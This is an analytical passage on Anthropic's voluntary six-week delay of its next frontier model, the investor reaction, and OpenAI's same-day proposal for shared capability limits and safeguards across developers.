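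Nothing in Anthropic's policy is known to have required the six-week delay. The company had dropped its duty to pause nine months earlier, so its voluntary delay supports the view that a developer can weaken its promises without taking less care. Six weeks is short, and outsiders can't easily check how much progress Anthropic gave up. Still, the delay didn't depend on anyone else acting, unlike the endorsements of September.

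Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the six-week delay, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Investors may have thought that caution would help the company, or that six weeks hardly mattered. Their reaction to a longer delay would show which.

OpenAI responded the same day with a different kind of measure. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed safety standards for all developers to share. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) describes these as agreed limits on how capable AI becomes, with new safeguards before each increase. A rule that binds every developer would solve more of the problem than one company's delay, but OpenAI gives up nothing until others agree to it.

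Amodei has said he could extend the delay if Anthropic's safety and security work isn't good enough by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). An extension would be most informative if a rival released a stronger model in the meantime, because Anthropic would then lose customers by waiting.
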